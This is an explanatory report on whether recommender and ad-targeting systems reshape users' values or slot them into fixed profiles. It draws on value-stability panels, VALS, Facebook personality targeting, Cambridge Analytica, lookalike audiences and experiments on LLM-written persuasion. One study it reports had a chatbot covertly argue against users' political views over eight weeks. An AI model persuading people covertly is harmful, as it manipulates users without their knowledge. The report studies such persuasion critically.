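# Do recommender and targeting systems shape users' values or fit users to fixed profiles?

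## The question, and how it can be tested

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos, songs or products a person sees. Targeting systems choose which people see an advertiser's message. Both are called personalisation, but *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains that most recommender algorithms work by finding patterns across users, on the principle that people who liked one thing also liked another. A prediction about one person therefore depends largely on what other people did.

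Ruth, an invented user, is twenty-six, bakes her own bread and keeps hens. She follows a few dozen people who do the same. Over a year, her feed fills with videos that praise large families, church on Sundays and wives who stay at home.

There are three possible explanations for how this came about. The first is that Ruth cares about tradition, perhaps more than her friends know, and the system has detected this and shows her what she would choose for herself. The second is that the system has assigned her a profile computed from other people. Many people who watch hen videos also watch the family videos, so the system predicts that Ruth will too, although she keeps hens because factory farming troubles her. The third is that the feed has changed her, so that she cared little about tradition in January but cares a good deal by December.

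A recommender system can both fit a user to a fixed profile and change her values. It may assign Ruth the wrong profile in January, show her material chosen for that profile for months, and change her so that she matches it by the end of the year. Its predictions about her are then accurate, and anyone who looked at her feed only in December would conclude that it served her well.

### Values, preferences, opinions and behaviour

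A value is a broad, lasting priority, such as security, tradition or care for others, that guides many choices. A preference is a narrower, more changeable liking for one item or outcome over another. An opinion is a judgement on a particular matter, such as a law or a candidate, and behaviour is what a person does. Ruth's concern for animals is a value, her liking for hen videos over cooking videos is a preference, her view that the government should ban cages is an opinion, and watching a video to the end is behaviour. Platforms mostly record behaviour and have to infer values, preferences and opinions.

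According to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), survey researchers think of values as deep and abstract but usually measure them with attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work. A study can therefore report a change in values when it has measured a change in opinions.

People's values and opinions are linked. In *The role of personal values in opinion formation*, Knafo-Noam, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) asked 7,248 Israelis during the war with Hamas about negotiating for the release of hostages. People who valued universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, tended to support a deal, while those who valued power and tradition tended to oppose one. Values measured before the first deal predicted opinions a year later, and people held opinions that fitted their values with more certainty and changed them less. Some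 people still changed their minds as the negotiations went on, but they may have been applying the same values to new facts. A feed may likewise change people's opinions without changing their values. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, described in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), found a shift in political opinions, but this doesn't establish whether anyone's values changed.

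Stated preferences, which people report when asked, must also be distinguished from revealed preferences, which observers infer from clicks, replies, viewing time or purchases. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating firm NewsGuard scores as unreliable. When asked to build an ideal feed for an invented person, they produced one that was higher in quality than a feed built to maximise engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap, so the results describe the gap but don't measure how common it is.

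Ruth's stated preference may not be her true one. People adjust their answers to make a better impression on an interviewer, and she may enjoy the family videos more than she would admit. Still, a system that learns only from her viewing cannot distinguish enjoyment from irritation or habit.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

To tell whether a feed fits someone's values, a researcher needs a list of values and a way to measure them. Most current work takes both from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values in 1992 and later refined them into nineteen, which fall into four clusters.

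| Cluster | Values | Opposite cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action; stimulation; hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Tradition; conformity to rules; conformity towards other people; personal security; societal security; humility; face (one's public image) | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power over people; power through resources | Self-transcendence |
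| Self-transcendence | Caring and dependability towards people close by; concern for all people; tolerance; protection of nature | Self-enhancement |

The boundaries between groups of values are not sharp. Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, place face under conservation, as this report does, while *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* places it under self-enhancement. Hedonism is also on the border between openness and self-enhancement.

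Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. Keeping a religious holiday, for example, satisfies both tradition and conformity. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, conflict because actions that serve one tend to hinder the other. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience the conflicts between opposing clusters of values.

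Because the values are arranged in a circle, anything that correlates with one value tends to correlate similarly with its neighbours and in the opposite direction with the values across the circle (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*). We can use this pattern to check claims about feeds. If the videos had really raised the weight Ruth gives to tradition, her conformity score should have risen somewhat too, and her self-direction and stimulation scores should have dropped. A jump in her tradition score alone would look more like noise.

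In one common questionnaire, respondents read 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and rate how much each person resembles them on a scale from 1 to 6. In an older one, they rate the importance of 57 items, such as wealth or politeness. Researchers then usually centre the scores by subtracting a respondent's average rating across all the values from their average rating for each value. This corrects for some people's habit of rating everything highly. It also suits a theory about priorities, because a person's centred scores cannot all rise together. If a feed raises one, it must lower at least one other.

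### How stable values are without any feed

To show that a system changed someone's values, we need to know how much values change anyway. The best evidence on this comes from panel studies, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly over years.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020 and measured nine of Schwartz's ten original values. One of their measures, rank-order stability, ranks people by how much they hold a value, such as security, in two surveys and correlates the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that nobody changed rank, and 0 means that the earlier ranking doesn't help predict the later one. Averaged over the nine values, the correlation was 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

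Those figures look low for something supposed to be lasting, probably in good part because people answer the same question a little differently on different days. The correlation was 0.53 between surveys one year apart and still between 0.52 and 0.53 between surveys three years apart, whereas steady, real change would have lowered the three-year figure further. If nobody's values truly changed in the first year, 0.53 is the highest correlation this questionnaire could produce. Dividing the twelve-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53 then gives about 0.83 as a rough estimate of how well the underlying order held over twelve years.

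Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70 overall, 0.72 among baby boomers and 0.51 among millennials, the youngest group. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years. Values kept changing until about the age of forty, with conservation and self-transcendence becoming more important and self-enhancement less so. Ruth is twenty-six, so the German data would lead us to expect some growth in her regard for tradition even if she had never opened the app.

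Values change faster during upheaval. The study *Value changes during war* (2025) covers 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35, questioned a few weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and again eight months later. In the second survey, they gave more importance to societal security and to power over people, and less to achievement and to self-direction in action. In Poland, Bojanowska and colleagues questioned 215 adults nine months before the first COVID-19 lockdown, and again two and four weeks into it. Personal security rose from 4.85 to 4.96 on the six-point scale, then fell to 4.89, which was not distinguishable from its starting level. Self-direction in thought rose from 4.84 to 5.05 and stayed up. Ten of the nineteen values rose and only hedonism fell. This fits poorly with a theory that values trade off against each other, but the ratings are uncentred, so people may just have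 rated everything a little higher.

Shifts of this kind can be brief. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (Tobita, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Finnish adolescents in which the importance of security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and soon returned to its earlier level. In the Polish figures, a national lockdown changed the importance of personal security by about a seventh of a standard deviation. A claim that a few weeks of reordered posts had a larger effect would need strong evidence.

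People's values may even vary with the time of year. In *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) used answers from 31,981 US respondents, collected on one website between 2007 and 2020. They pooled the answers into a single typical year of 52 weekly averages and fitted waves with one peak and with two peaks a year. They then repeated the analysis fourteen times, leaving out a different year each time. Cycles in four values remained after these checks. Conformity was highest in February and March, with a smaller peak in late summer. Achievement and power peaked in January and early February, and again, more weakly, in July. Benevolence peaked in April and October.

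The effect is tiny for any one person, but the two-peak wave accounts for 17 per cent of the week-to-week variation in average conformity. Different people answered each week, so the cycle could partly reflect who visits such a website in February. Bazaz and colleagues nonetheless warn that the cycle could distort studies that measure values before and after an intervention. A researcher who tested users' conformity in March, gave them all a new feed and tested them again in June might well find a fall that the feed did not cause.

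### Selective exposure

Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose content that agrees with what they already think or value. The review *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy* treats it as a possible source of polarisation, separate from platform design and algorithms. However, their effects are hard to tell apart in a record of what someone saw.

Suppose a researcher finds that Ruth's feed closely matches her values. Ruth may have produced the match by following people like her, or the algorithm may have produced it by picking suitable posts from a mixed supply. Or earlier posts may have moved her values towards the feed, in which case the match is the result of influence and is not evidence that the system targeted her accurately. These causes also reinforce one another. Ruth's choices in spring train the ranking she sees in summer, which limits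 what she can choose in autumn. *Platform architecture is associated with the form and breadth of public engagement* calls such loops "reinforcing spirals".

A single survey, however careful, cannot show whether a system changed its users' values or adapted to them. Ionescu, Ciuperca and colleagues (2024), in *Personal values clusters and their associations to social media behaviors*, asked 151 medical students in Romania about their values, their feeds and how social media had changed them. About 30 per cent reported a large change in their tolerance of sexual minorities. Social media may have caused this, or the students may have been becoming more tolerant in their first years at university and followed different people as a result. In either case, they were relying on memory for what they used to think. Stray and colleagues list the causal effects of recommenders among the field's open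 problems, and note that these are hard to separate from what users themselves create, watch and share on several platforms at once.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a feed serves Ruth, a researcher has to learn how she ranks her values from something other than her clicks, work out how strongly the posts in her feed express each value, and compare the two rankings. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this for X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, using Schwartz's nineteen values. The comparison needs a baseline, because most people rank caring for those close to them near the top and power near the bottom, so almost any feed full of kindness will match almost anyone. Ruth's feed should match her values better than it matches a stranger's, and better than an unranked list of posts from the people she follows would match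 hers.

Coding posts for values is itself difficult. The 1,079 people who labelled the values in 5,211 social media posts for *Whose Values?* (2025) agreed little with one another, and language models agreed little with them. One person sees tradition in a video of a family praying where another sees caring, so a poor match between a feed and a user's values may come from how the posts were labelled.

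If the filing account is right, Ruth's feed should make mistakes where she differs from people with similar viewing records, because it will match their preferences instead of hers. These mistakes will be hard to see in users who are typical of their group, since a profile built from the group fits them anyway, so it is better to study users whose stated values differ from the group's. A company could also keep Ruth's own history fixed, retrain the system on a different set of other users, and measure how much her feed changes. This would show how much her feed depends on other users, but not whether she is worse off for it.

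Random assignment is the strongest design for testing whether these systems change users' values. If chance decides who gets which feed, the groups will on average start out alike in values, age and habits of selective exposure, and both will experience the same seasons and news. The experiments that altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020 used this design to measure effects on political attitudes and behaviour. Researchers also need to measure users' values before the feeds diverge, while they differ, and some months after they return to normal, to distinguish a lasting shift from one that fades, like the Finnish one.

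The combined case, in which Ruth drifts towards her profile, is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose she scores one standard deviation below average on tradition in January. If two measurements correlate at about 0.53, as in the Dutch panel, her expected score the next time is only about half a standard deviation below average, even if her feed has no effect, because part of an extreme score is usually luck. A profile averaged over many people lies nearer the middle than most of those people do, so measurement error will make Ruth appear to move towards it. Only a comparison with similar users on a different feed can show whether she moved further than measurement error would explain.

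## Market segments and personality-targeted advertising

Advertisers were sorting people into profiles long before platforms ranked feeds. A market segment is a group of customers whom a seller treats alike because they share a trait such as age, income or outlook. The seller defines the segments before placing people in them, so segmentation is the clearest case of a profile fixed in advance.

### Sorting consumers into named types

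The research institute SRI International launched one of the best-known schemes, Values and Lifestyles (VALS), in 1978. According to *The Framework*, a guide to the system, VALS grew out of the work of Arnold Mitchell, a consumer futurist who wanted to explain why American society had fragmented in the 1960s. Marketers encouraged Mitchell to adapt his model for their use, and SRI International's *VALS™ market research* describes VALS as a way to find what motivates people's purchases.

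Mitchell's book *The Nine American Lifestyles* (1983) described nine types of Americans. Survivors and Sustainers struggled to meet basic needs. Belongers, Emulators and Achievers looked to other people for their standards, while the I-Am-Me, Experiential and Societally Conscious types looked to themselves. The Integrated, a small group, did both. Researchers asked people about their attitudes and circumstances and assigned each person to the type whose typical answers best matched theirs. An advertiser could then look up what people of that type bought and watched.

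Despite its name, VALS measured much besides values. In an account reprinted in 1983, SRI International's own researchers listed attitudes, needs, wants, beliefs and demographics as the basis for sorting. Two people could share a type because of similar incomes and habits, even if they ranked security and tradition quite differently.

Assigning Ruth, the invented hen-keeper, to a single type also loses information about her. Her home baking might make her look like a Belonger, a type attached to family and convention, while her worry about factory farming might make her look Societally Conscious. If she scores only slightly higher as a Belonger, the label records neither her second-closest type nor the answers that decided the result. She receives the same advertisements as someone who fits the type perfectly.

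If a trait follows a bell curve and a researcher records only whether each person is above or below average, those two labels capture 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the variation between people. The other 36 per cent, which lies between people with the same label, is lost. A scheme like VALS will usually lose more on any one question, because a single label has to summarise a person's answers to all of them. Even recording each of Schwartz's nineteen values only as high or low would allow 524,288 profiles. Many of those would be rare, since neighbouring values tend to go together, but nine types are far too few to cover the rest.

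This loss may not matter to an advertiser. A magazine prints the same page for every reader, and an advertisement that suits the average Belonger slightly better will sell slightly more. The loss matters more when a company can show each person something different and says it knows them.

### Predicting personality from Facebook likes

Psychological targeting uses what people do online to estimate how they would answer a personality questionnaire, then tailors messages to those estimates. This makes it possible to sort people who have never filled in the questionnaire. The method usually relies on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits describe how a person tends to behave and feel rather than what they think is important, so a shy person may value tradition or adventure.

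Much of the early work used myPersonality, a Facebook quiz developed by academics at the University of Cambridge. People who took the quiz supplied their trait scores and their "likes", the pages they had publicly endorsed. Researchers could then learn which likes went with which scores and apply the pattern to people who had never taken the quiz. The *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), records the academics' claim that 68 likes were enough to predict a number of traits, as well as ethnicity and political affiliation, with high accuracy.

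In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues applied the method to real advertising. Facebook let advertisers select people by their likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore calculated the average trait scores of the myPersonality users who had liked each page, and chose pages whose fans scored especially high or low. For example, they used likes for "Stargate" and "Computers" to target introverts, and likes for "Making People Laugh" to target extraverts.

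Matz and colleagues inferred the personality of each person who saw the advertisements from a single like, rather than measuring it individually. They counted a woman who liked "Stargate" as an introvert because other people who liked it had, on average, described themselves as introverted. They argue that this makes their results a conservative estimate, since a prediction from someone's full history would be more accurate.

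The first study advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days, with some advertisements written for extraverts and others for introverts. The second promoted a crossword app for twelve days, with advertisements written for people high or low in openness. Each audience saw advertisements that matched its supposed personality and advertisements that did not.

| Audience | Bought or installed after a matching ad | Bought or installed after a mismatched ad |
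|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty retailer) | 121 of 762,197 (0.016%) | 62 of 762,218 (0.008%) |
| Extraverts (beauty retailer) | 117 of 814,308 (0.014%) | 90 of 791,270 (0.011%) |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 174 of 18,210 (0.96%) | 37 of 8,926 (0.41%) |
| High openness (crossword app) | 140 of 29,277 (0.48%) | 149 of 27,763 (0.54%) |

Women who saw a beauty advertisement matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, but this amounted to only about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks. It raised installs of a crossword app by about 31 per cent overall, but only because of people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after the mismatched advertisement, though that difference could be due to chance.

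The third study promoted a game in which players shoot bubbles. The company already advertised it to fans of similar games, whose average extraversion score was −0.25, which Matz and colleagues call highly introverted. The researchers replaced the company's usual text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with one meant for introverts, which began "Phew! Hard day?" Installs rose from 0.32 to 0.37 per cent of the people reached. The study had no extraverted audience, so part of the increase may have come from the new text being a better advertisement for anyone, although the researchers say that this does not explain the whole effect. If the score is in standard deviations and the fans vary as much as other people do, about 40 per cent of them were more extraverted than average but were still shown the text meant for introverts.

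### Who saw which advertisement

In a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the study, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that viewers were not randomly assigned to advertisements. Facebook's delivery system favours showing each advertisement to people it predicts are likely to respond. Within the introverted audience, the lively advertisement and the quiet one may therefore have reached different women. If the women who saw the quiet one were already more likely to buy, that advertisement would have sold more whether or not it suited their personalities. Matz and colleagues had adjusted their results for age, but the delivery system uses far more information than age.

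Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their findings, and proposed that later researchers use the platform's own tool for comparing advertisements. Their crossed design gives some support to their claim about optimisation. If the system had only found better customers for the quiet advertisement, that advertisement's sales would have risen in both audiences. To produce an apparent matching effect, the system would have to find better customers for the quiet advertisement among introverts and for the lively one among extraverts. This could happen, because the system picks viewers separately for each combination of advertisement and audience, but it would require more of a coincidence.

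The crossword study is easier to doubt. Its whole effect on installs came from people low in openness, and in that group the matching advertisement reached about twice as many people as the mismatched one. This imbalance shows that people were not assigned to the advertisements by an even random split, although it does not prove that the two advertisements reached different kinds of people.

The proposed remedy turned out to have the same problem. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that the platforms' comparison tools deliver each advertisement to a different mix of users, and that researchers cannot detect how the mixes differ. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, criticise marketing researchers for continuing to misdescribe such tests. The uneven delivery is acceptable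 to an advertiser who only wants to know which version sells more, since the system will also choose the viewers next month. But it means we cannot tell from the three campaigns how much of the gain came from matching the message to the trait.

### Cambridge Analytica

While Matz and colleagues were selling crossword apps, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was saying that it could do something similar with voters. Cambridge Analytica was the brand that SCL, a British group of companies, mostly operated under. SCL claimed in its marketing material to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", and its clients worked on American elections.

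The personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who, like the makers of myPersonality, had worked at Cambridge's psychometrics centre. According to the ICO's 2018 report, SCL first approached David Stillwell, who ran myPersonality, but he refused because of data protection concerns. Kogan then adapted an app of his own. A survey company paid people less than a dollar each to log in through Facebook and take a detailed personality test, and about 320,000 did. By default, the app also collected their Facebook friends' likes. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people.

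Almost none of these people had answered a questionnaire. Kogan's company fitted a model to the test-takers' answers and likes, then used it to predict their friends' personalities. SCL matched the results to names in American voter files and added further predictions, such as which party a person favoured. It then looked for clusters of similar people that campaigns could advertise to. The psychological profile used to place a voter in a segment was therefore usually a guess based on other people's questionnaires.

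The regulator seized servers and computers from the company and tried to reconstruct what it had done. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reported the results to Parliament in a letter (ICO, 2020). She concluded that the figure of 5,000 data points may have been an exaggeration. Her office had only an incomplete record of the data, from September 2015. According to that record, a person who appeared in all the main lists of voters, consumers and Facebook users would have had a little over 4,100 data points, ten of them from personality inventories. Only about 30 million people had any Facebook data.

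SCL mostly used free, widely available software libraries and tested standard models to see which predicted best, and the investigators found no secret technology. Denham noted that the models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company's leaders were saying in public.

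The regulator found that the company had broken data protection law. The people who took the test and their friends did not know that Cambridge Analytica would receive their data and use it to infer their politics, and had not validly consented. The regulator suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not establish which data went into which part of a campaign. It also found that SCL took no part in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Investigators examined how the company had handled personal data and did not test whether its advertisements changed anyone's mind.

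### Whether finer tailoring persuades more

Survey experiments can test this more directly, because researchers randomly assign the message each person sees. In 2022, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran one of the most thorough, which MIT News described a year later in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people saw video advertisements for an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, or for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers used their answers to train a model to predict which video worked best on which kind of person. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the video the model picked for them, the video that had worked best overall, a random video or no video.

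Choosing a video by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70 per cent more persuasive than showing everyone the single best video. Using more characteristics, up to four, brought no further gain. The benefit also depended on the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that even randomly chosen videos changed opinion on basic income, whereas opinion on immigration shifted clearly only when the model chose them.

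Tappin and colleagues could only choose among finished videos. A language model can write a new message for each reader, and many people expected this to make tailoring much more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant, such as age, education and party, and had it write a short political message on the spot. For comparison, other participants read an untailored message or one tailored to characteristics they did not have. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

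| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did no better than generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Messages that used nine facts were no more persuasive than messages that used one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may treat the most common opinion in a group, such as Democrats, as everyone's, and so write stereotyped messages that put people off. If so, the messages missed the differences within groups, as VALS did, even though each reader got her own message. This may also explain why Tappin and colleagues got a better result, since their model had learned from people's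 actual responses to each video and GPT-4 had no such data.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied conversations rather than single messages. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In some conversations, the model knew the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers had trained the model on personal data, or used a second model with access to that data to pick the most persuasive reply. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By contrast, telling the model to provide plenty of information raised the shift from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

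Even the unpersonalised models in that experiment could read and respond to what people wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what the extra data added, and the full effect of adapting to someone could be larger. Both experiments also used models that are now well behind the best ones.

Results since then have been uneven. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Appeals tailored to people's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies, in which the human writers were addressing their own group. Wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) ran three experiments with 618 people and at first found only weak and inconsistent benefits from matching messages to personality. The personality versions had differed in what they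 said about the product as well as in style. When the researchers made every version describe the same core features and vary only in style, the benefits became reliable.

Some of the more striking figures compare AI with human persuaders, rather than tailored with generic messages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that when both AI and humans wrote personality-matched advertisements, participants preferred the AI-written ones 51.1 per cent of the time and the human-written ones 48.9 per cent. The paper also cites a debating experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in roughly two thirds of trials. Measuring what those facts contributed requires a comparison with GPT-4 without them. According to the paper, Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested several strategies for AI-written persuasion and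 found only modest gains over a well-made generic message.

Estimates of persuasion also depend on how researchers measure it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports four studies of political advertisements matched to personality, estimates that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. It counts people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, but these ratings may not match what people later think or do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

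Tailoring a message to one well-chosen fact about a person sometimes makes it much more effective, but tailoring it to more facts has added little. Personalised messages written by language models have so far done only slightly better than good generic ones, or no better.

### Matching a value and changing it

A message matched to someone's values appeals to those values as they are in order to change something else. A campaign to ban cages for hens might tell Ruth that animals suffer in them, and tell her grandfather that farmers in his day managed without them. If both come to support the ban, their opinions have changed, but her concern for animals and his regard for tradition have not. Psychologists call this moral reframing. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it among other strategies and found that models using it were less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they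 could.

Such messages may also strengthen the values they appeal to. Someone who hears every week that tradition is a reason to vote, eat and shop in a certain way might come to care more about tradition. The experiments above did not test this, because they measured purchases, donations, policy opinions or ratings of the messages rather than changes in people's values.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to this kind of repeated exposure, although it did not compare tailored with generic messages. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they instructed it to argue quietly against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. These users' opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single conversation in which the chatbot argued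 openly. One reason is that the subject never came up for 40 per cent of these users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. A value that someone has held for years should be harder to change. However, a chatbot can raise a topic only when the conversation allows it, while a feed can show Ruth the same kind of post every day.

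## Lookalike audiences in advertising

To build a lookalike audience, an advertiser gives a platform a list of people, usually its own customers, called a seed audience, and the platform finds other users who resemble them. Unlike VALS, this method doesn't sort people into named types. According to Jon Loomer Digital's *5. Lookalike Audiences*, a lesson from a training site for Facebook advertisers, the tool appeared on Facebook in 2013 and spared advertisers much of the guesswork about which interests their customers shared.

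Suppose a company that sells hen houses uploads the email addresses of its 5,000 customers to an advertising platform. Ruth has never heard of the company. Whether she sees its advertisement depends on who those customers are and how the platform compares her with them.

### From a seed to an audience

The platform first matches the email addresses to its own users. To compare users, it usually gives each of them an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar people close together. *Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (Peng, Liu and Shen, 2023) describes how Walmart does this for the emails and phone notifications it sends to shoppers. A neural network computes 128 numbers for each customer from what they have bought, visited and responded to, and from details such as gender, education, occupation and address.

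To teach the network which customers have similar purchases, Peng and colleagues count each customer's orders in every product category and take the cosine of the angle between two customers' lists of counts. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they share no category. If Ruth has ordered flour three times and chicken feed four times, her list is (3, 4). A customer whose list is (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 with her, because only the proportions matter. Someone who has ordered flour five times and never bought feed has the list (5, 0) and a similarity of 0.6 with her. Walmart's engineers train the network until the cosine between two customers' embeddings is close to the cosine between their orders.

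The engineers can also define similarity by visits to the website or by responses to earlier campaigns, and each definition produces different neighbours. None of these definitions is based on customers' values, so two people who buy the same feed for opposite reasons can look identical.

Walmart computes embeddings for all its customers in advance. When a campaign begins, the system looks up the seed customers' embeddings, searches for their nearest neighbours among hundreds of millions of people, and ranks the results.

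A cut-off then determines how far down the ranking the audience extends. Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, gives the settings for Facebook and Instagram. Google's *Lookalike audiences* covers Display & Video 360, a tool for large advertisers, and Google's *Use Lookalike segments in Demand Gen campaigns as a Targeting Constraint* covers Demand Gen, a type of campaign that runs on YouTube and other Google services.

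| Setting | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest seed | 100 people | More than 100 people in Demand Gen; 1,000 in Display & Video 360 |
| Size of audience | 1% to 20% of a country, in steps of 1% | 2.5%, 5% or 10% of users in the target location |
| Named options | Similarity (top 1%); Greater Reach (top 5%) | Narrow (2.5%); Balanced (5%); Broad (10%) |
| Refresh | Every 3 days while in use | Every 1 to 2 days |

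These cut-offs are shares of a population and do not require any particular degree of similarity. In a country with 200 million users, Meta's narrowest setting selects two million people, whether or not that many closely resemble the seed. If the seed has only 100 members, that is 20,000 lookalikes per member. Meta also warns that lookalikes may not share the seed's gender or location.

### Distance and classification

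Platforms score similarity in two main ways. They can measure how close each user is to the seed, for example by averaging the user's cosine similarity with every seed member. Or they can train a classifier, a model that learns to tell seed users from other people, and rank everyone by their estimated probability of belonging to the seed group. In *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation*, Carvalhaes (2023) points out that a classifier's highest-ranked users are not necessarily most like the seed.

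The reason lies in Bayes' theorem. Let f(x) be the density of seed users at a point x, meaning how common they are there, and let g(x) be the density of the people used for comparison. If the training data contain n₁ seed users and n₀ others, a well-trained classifier gives a user at x the probability

p(seed | x) = n₁f(x) / (n₀g(x) + n₁f(x)).

A user can therefore score highly because seed users are common at x, or because other people are very rare there.

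In a simple example, the public averages 0 on a measure of interest in animal welfare, and the hen-house customers average 2. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of each. It gives someone who scores 2, like a typical customer, a 0.88 probability of being a customer. Someone who scores 4 gets 0.998, although only about 2 per cent of customers score that high. A ranking by distance from the average customer would put the person who scores 2 first. The classifier might therefore rank a full-time animal-rights campaigner above Ruth, even though the campaigner may object to keeping hens.

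Carvalhaes proposes training the classifier against artificial users spread evenly over the whole space. This makes g(x), the density of the comparison users, constant, so the score is highest where seed users are most common. The test used 70,000 images of handwritten digits in place of people. The classifier received 250 images of one digit as a seed and picked the 7,000 images it scored highest. On average, 90 per cent of its picks showed the right digit, and it found 93 per cent of the target images. A classifier trained to separate the seed from one other digit picked more images of the wrong digits. That comparison overstates the proposal's advantage, because advertising platforms more often train against a random sample of users, or against people who saw an advertisement and ignored it.

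The classifier's behaviour may not bother an advertiser, who cares more about finding buyers than finding people who resemble existing customers. The traits that set customers apart from the public may well predict who will buy. But Ruth would receive the advertisement because she shares the customers' most distinctive trait, and she might have little else in common with them.

### Averaging across people

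Distance measures have a different weakness when the seed is mixed. In a simplified embedding, the first number could stand for interest in animal welfare and the second for interest in traditional family life. Real embeddings have many more numbers, few with such a clear meaning.

In a simplified case, the hen-house company's seed has four customers. Two, at (1, 0), keep hens because factory farming troubles them. The other two, at (0, 1), keep hens because their grandparents did. The average of all four is (0.5, 0.5). The table compares Ruth, at (1, 0), with a user at (0.7, 0.7) who has a moderate interest in both subjects.

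| User | Similarity to the average | Similarity to each animal-welfare customer | Similarity to each traditional customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| In-between user (0.7, 0.7) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The in-between user matches the average perfectly but does not closely resemble any customer. Ruth is identical to two of the four customers but still ranks lower. She also ranks lower when each user's similarities to the four customers are averaged, because she gets 0.5 and the in-between user gets 0.71.

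The platform could score each user by the single most similar seed member, which would put Ruth first. But most seeds contain a few people who don't belong, such as someone who bought a hen house as a wedding present. Anyone who resembled that buyer would score as high as Ruth.

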